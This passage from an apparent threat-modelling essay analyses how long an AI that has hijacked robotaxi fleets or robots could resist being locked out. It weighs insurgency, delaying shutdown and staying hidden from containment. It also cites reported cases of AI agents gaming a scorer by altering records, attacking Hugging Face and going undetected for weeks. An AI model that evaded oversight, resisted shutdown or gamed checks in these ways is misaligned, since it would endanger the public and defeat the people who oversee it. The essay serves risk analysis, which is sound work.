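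Neither case measures how long an AI could resist people who were trying to remove it. The July agents were trying to get a passing score on a test. METR found that they had researched ways to alter the records of their work, but they did this to fool an automated scorer they believed would read them. An AI trying to keep its access might last longer than either incident suggests.

Neither case involved vehicles, either, and people would notice hijacked vehicles sooner because they could see something was wrong without monitoring software. In Wuhan, people were calling the police within about 20 minutes. The 2026 incidents are therefore better evidence about the quiet period before an attack, when an intruder might read a fleet's data for weeks. Once the cars began to block streets or hit people, the intruder would probably keep access for hours or days.

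### What each view needs

On the insurgency view, the AI would need to keep its access the longest, because sustained coercion depends on people expecting the machines to return the next day. Suppose the AI carried out one wave a day. For an even chance of lasting a week, its probability *s* of keeping access after each wave would have to be about 0.89, since 0.89⁶ is about 0.5. For a month, *s* would have to be about 0.98. The AI would have to keep its access while the company, the carriers and the government were trying to lock it out, and it would need fresh or recharged machines every day.

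RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise assumes that the AI is still active a week later and has spread worldwide, so it isn't evidence that hijacked machines could last that long. An AI that had spread so widely would have many other ways to regain access to a fleet, and it wouldn't need the cars to survive.

Quiet surveillance could last for months, but the AI would risk losing its access each time it threatened someone with a recording, so it could hardly keep coercing a whole population this way.

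Buying time would require much less. Even if the AI lost its access within minutes, cars left blocking the roads could delay people for hours, and perhaps for days if the company couldn't restart them. An AI that needed one more evening could plausibly get it this way. The delay would affect people who had to travel, such as engineers on their way to a data centre, but not staff who could shut down the AI's software remotely.

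However, an AI might gain more time by staying hidden than by blocking traffic. In July, nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the first steps to contain them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done. An undiscovered AI would give up that kind of advantage if it used a fleet openly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control of resources before anyone detects it, which is a reason for the AI to stay hidden for as long as it can. Hijacking cars would make most sense for an AI that people had already found and that needed only a few more hours to gain something lasting.

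If the aim is only disruption, hijacked machines are already enough. Gartzke's argument would lead us to expect jams that last for hours and closures that end within a day or two, although these could still cause deaths.

### What would change the answer

An active effect ends when it reaches the first of its limits, so automatic charging would prolong it only if energy would otherwise run out first. If a company locks an intruder out after three hours, charging makes no difference to a car that could have driven for 13 hours. It would also add little to quiet surveillance, because the owner already keeps the machine charged. Charging would matter if an intruder kept control of cars for several days after the owner had stopped looking after them, but the company could still switch off the chargers or lock the depot gate.

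Larger fleets would mainly prolong passive effects. At 45 minutes per car, ten crews would need 90 hours to tow the roughly 1,200 cars Waymo has in the San Francisco area. If that fleet grew fivefold, in line with the company's national plan, the same crews would need 450 hours, or almost 19 days. The city would presumably bring in more crews, and the company might still be able to drive most of the cars away. A larger fleet could also lengthen the cyber window, because suspending the service would do more harm. A company can suspend a service that carries a small share of a city's passengers with little hesitation. If most people relied on it to get to work or to hospital, managers might wait for better evidence of an intrusion, and the intruder would keep its access while they waited.

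General-purpose robots could change the answer most because they might relax all three limits at once. A robot with capable hands could plug in a car, change its tyre or replace another robot's battery. If it ran a capable AI on its own computer, it could keep adapting its plans after losing its connection. Unlike a stalled taxi, it could also resist the people who came to remove it.

Such robots would still need electricity, spare parts and a place that people couldn't easily enter or cut off. With the short battery life and frequent repairs that Lee describes, they would spend much of their time on their own upkeep. They could hold ground only once they could maintain one another faster than people could disable them. If the AI were running on the robots by then, locking it out of a company's servers would no longer end its control.
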